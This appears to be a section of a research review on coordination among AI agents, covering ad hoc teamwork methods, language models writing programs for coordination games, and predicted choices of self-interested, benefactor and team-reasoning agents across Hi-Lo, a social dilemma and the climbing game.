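Another of Hayler and colleagues' games resembles Hi-Lo. One lever paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and a different lever had a large red arrow on it. When the models wrote programs to play this game, Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher-paying lever, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Two players can coordinate using either rule, but only if both use the same one.

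Chirra and colleagues obtained much better results with newer models that could test and revise their programs for up to two hours. Each model was told that its program had to work with programs written independently, but it could test the program only with partners it wrote itself. In one simulated kitchen where partners must form a convention as they go, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 231 in self-play and 218 with separately written ones. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 194 and −30. Programs by different models also worked well together. Shared knowledge from the models' original training may have helped, but GPT-6 Astra's programs beat every earlier method in cross-play even though the model could not name any of the six kitchens.

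When the researchers instead asked for the highest self-play score, the more capable models wrote programs that scored higher in self-play but had a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. The same model can therefore produce either a private convention or a policy that works with unfamiliar partners, depending on what its designers ask it to maximise.

### Ad hoc teamwork

In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins teammates it has never met and cannot agree on anything with them beforehand. Unlike the designers in Hu and colleagues' problem, these teammates may not have prepared for strangers, so the agent has to learn what its teammates are like from how they act.

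Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, train such an agent against teammates designed to expose its weaknesses. They measure a weakness by regret:

regret = team's reward with the best reply to this teammate − team's reward with the agent

ROTATE alternates between creating teammates that raise the agent's regret and training the agent to lower it. A teammate could also raise regret by playing well with its ideal partner and badly with everyone else, so ROTATE rewards teammates for staying competent in every situation that arises during training. It clearly outperformed earlier methods with unseen teammates in the cooking game Overcooked and in a food-gathering game.

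An agent sometimes cannot achieve zero regret with every possible teammate. Suppose there are two objects, and two agents moving at the same time must each fetch a different one. One possible teammate always fetches the first object and another always fetches the second. An agent that cannot tell which teammate it has will sometimes choose the wrong object.

Teammates may also be strangers to each other. *PACT* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three types of teammate, A, B and C. The agent should take action 1 unless its two teammates are an A and a C, in which case it should take action 0. If it trains only with teammates of the same type, it can succeed every time by taking action 1. With mixed pairs, action 1 is right only two times in three. The paper's method learns to recognise the types and how they interact. It was tested with predators chasing prey and in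 four battles from the video game StarCraft, where it improved performance with unfamiliar types of teammate by an average of 21.0 per cent over earlier methods.

*ToMCAT* (Sequeira, Sadhu and Gervasio, 2025) describes an agent that infers its teammates' goals, plans for the whole team, and replans whenever events depart from the plan. In a simulated kitchen, replanning only when necessary saved computation without hurting the team's performance. The agent's inferences about its teammates mattered most when it had no earlier information about them. *Dreaming of Others* (Leroy-Stone, 2026) proposes a related design in which an agent imagines future events using separate models of its surroundings and its teammate. The paper reports no experiments.

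It is unclear how much modelling teammates helps in general. The benchmark study *JaxAHT* (2026) found that no ad hoc teamwork method was consistently best, and that modelling teammates helped mainly in tasks with distinct roles. It also found that estimates of how well the best reply can do are too low when that reply is trained from scratch, which would make an agent's regret look smaller than it is.

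### Best replies or a plan for the team

Most ad hoc teamwork methods produce team benefactors because they train the agent to make the best reply to each teammate. ToMCAT's agent comes closer to team reasoning because it generates everyone's actions together. But it bases those actions on a prediction of what its teammates will do, and it can pursue its own goals.

Circumspect team reasoning also allows for unreliable partners but treats them differently. Suppose two agents play the second dilemma and share the average payoff: 3 if both cooperate, 1 if only one does and 2 if neither does. If a partner cooperates 40 per cent of the time regardless of what the other agent does, cooperating averages 1.8 and defecting averages 1.6. A benefactor should cooperate, and so should a team reasoner who knows the partner's behaviour is fixed.

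Suppose the partner has a 40 per cent chance of reasoning as a team member and otherwise defects. A plan to cooperate still yields 1.8 for an agent that follows it. But under a plan to defect, the partner would certainly defect too and the pair would get 2, so the team reasoner defects. Tests with fixed teammates cannot reveal this difference, because those teammates' behaviour does not depend on which plan is best.

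### Predictions for three kinds of agent

In the table, a reliable partner always chooses by the same method as the agent. An unreliable partner does so with 40 per cent probability. Otherwise it chooses Low in Hi-Lo, defects in the second dilemma, or takes row 2 or column 2 in the climbing game. Row 2 and column 2 together yield 7 in that game, while the best combination yields 11. The agents know the probability and play only once. Where the table lists two possible choices, the agent's choice depends on what training has led it to expect.

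| Game and partner | Self-interested learner | Team benefactor | Team reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hi-Lo, reliable** | High or Low | High or Low | High |
| **Hi-Lo, unreliable** | High or Low | High or Low | Low |
| **Second dilemma, reliable** | Defect | Cooperate or defect | Cooperate |
| **Second dilemma, unreliable** | Defect | Cooperate or defect | Defect |
| **Climbing game, reliable** | Aim for 11 or 7 | Aim for 11 or 7 | Aim for 11 |
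| **Climbing game, unreliable** | Aim for 7 | Aim for 7 | Aim for 7 |

The first two columns differ only in the dilemma, because the players have identical payoffs in the other games. With an unreliable partner in the climbing game, aiming for 11 would average −13.6, so all three agents play safe.

Researchers would need to compare agents with different training histories to identify a team reasoner in Hi-Lo. Independent learners that start with a strong tendency to choose Low will keep choosing it, whereas a team reasoner should choose High with a reliable partner whatever its history.

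Existing experiments fill only part of the table:

- **Second dilemma, self-interested learner:** Madhushani and colleagues' selfish agent defected against every partner in a similar Prisoner's Dilemma.
- **Climbing game, reliable partner:** standard learners with a shared reward usually missed the best combination and optimistic ones found it, but they all played with their training partners, not with strangers.
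- **Hi-Lo, reliable partner:** Hayler and colleagues' lever game comes close, but the red arrow gave the models a second way to coordinate.

The cells for benefactors and team reasoners in the second dilemma remain empty, as do those for unreliable partners in Hi-Lo and the climbing game. One reason is that the vast majority of ad hoc teamwork research gives all agents a common reward, according to *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026). Another is that researchers usually vary the partners' habits rather than the chance that a partner will look for the same plan.

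Researchers could fill the dilemma's cells by combining Chirra and colleagues' method with the experiment suggested earlier for people, in which a computer changes some choices to defection at a known rate. They would have models write programs for the second dilemma, with the average payoff as a shared reward, and then pair programs that were written separately.
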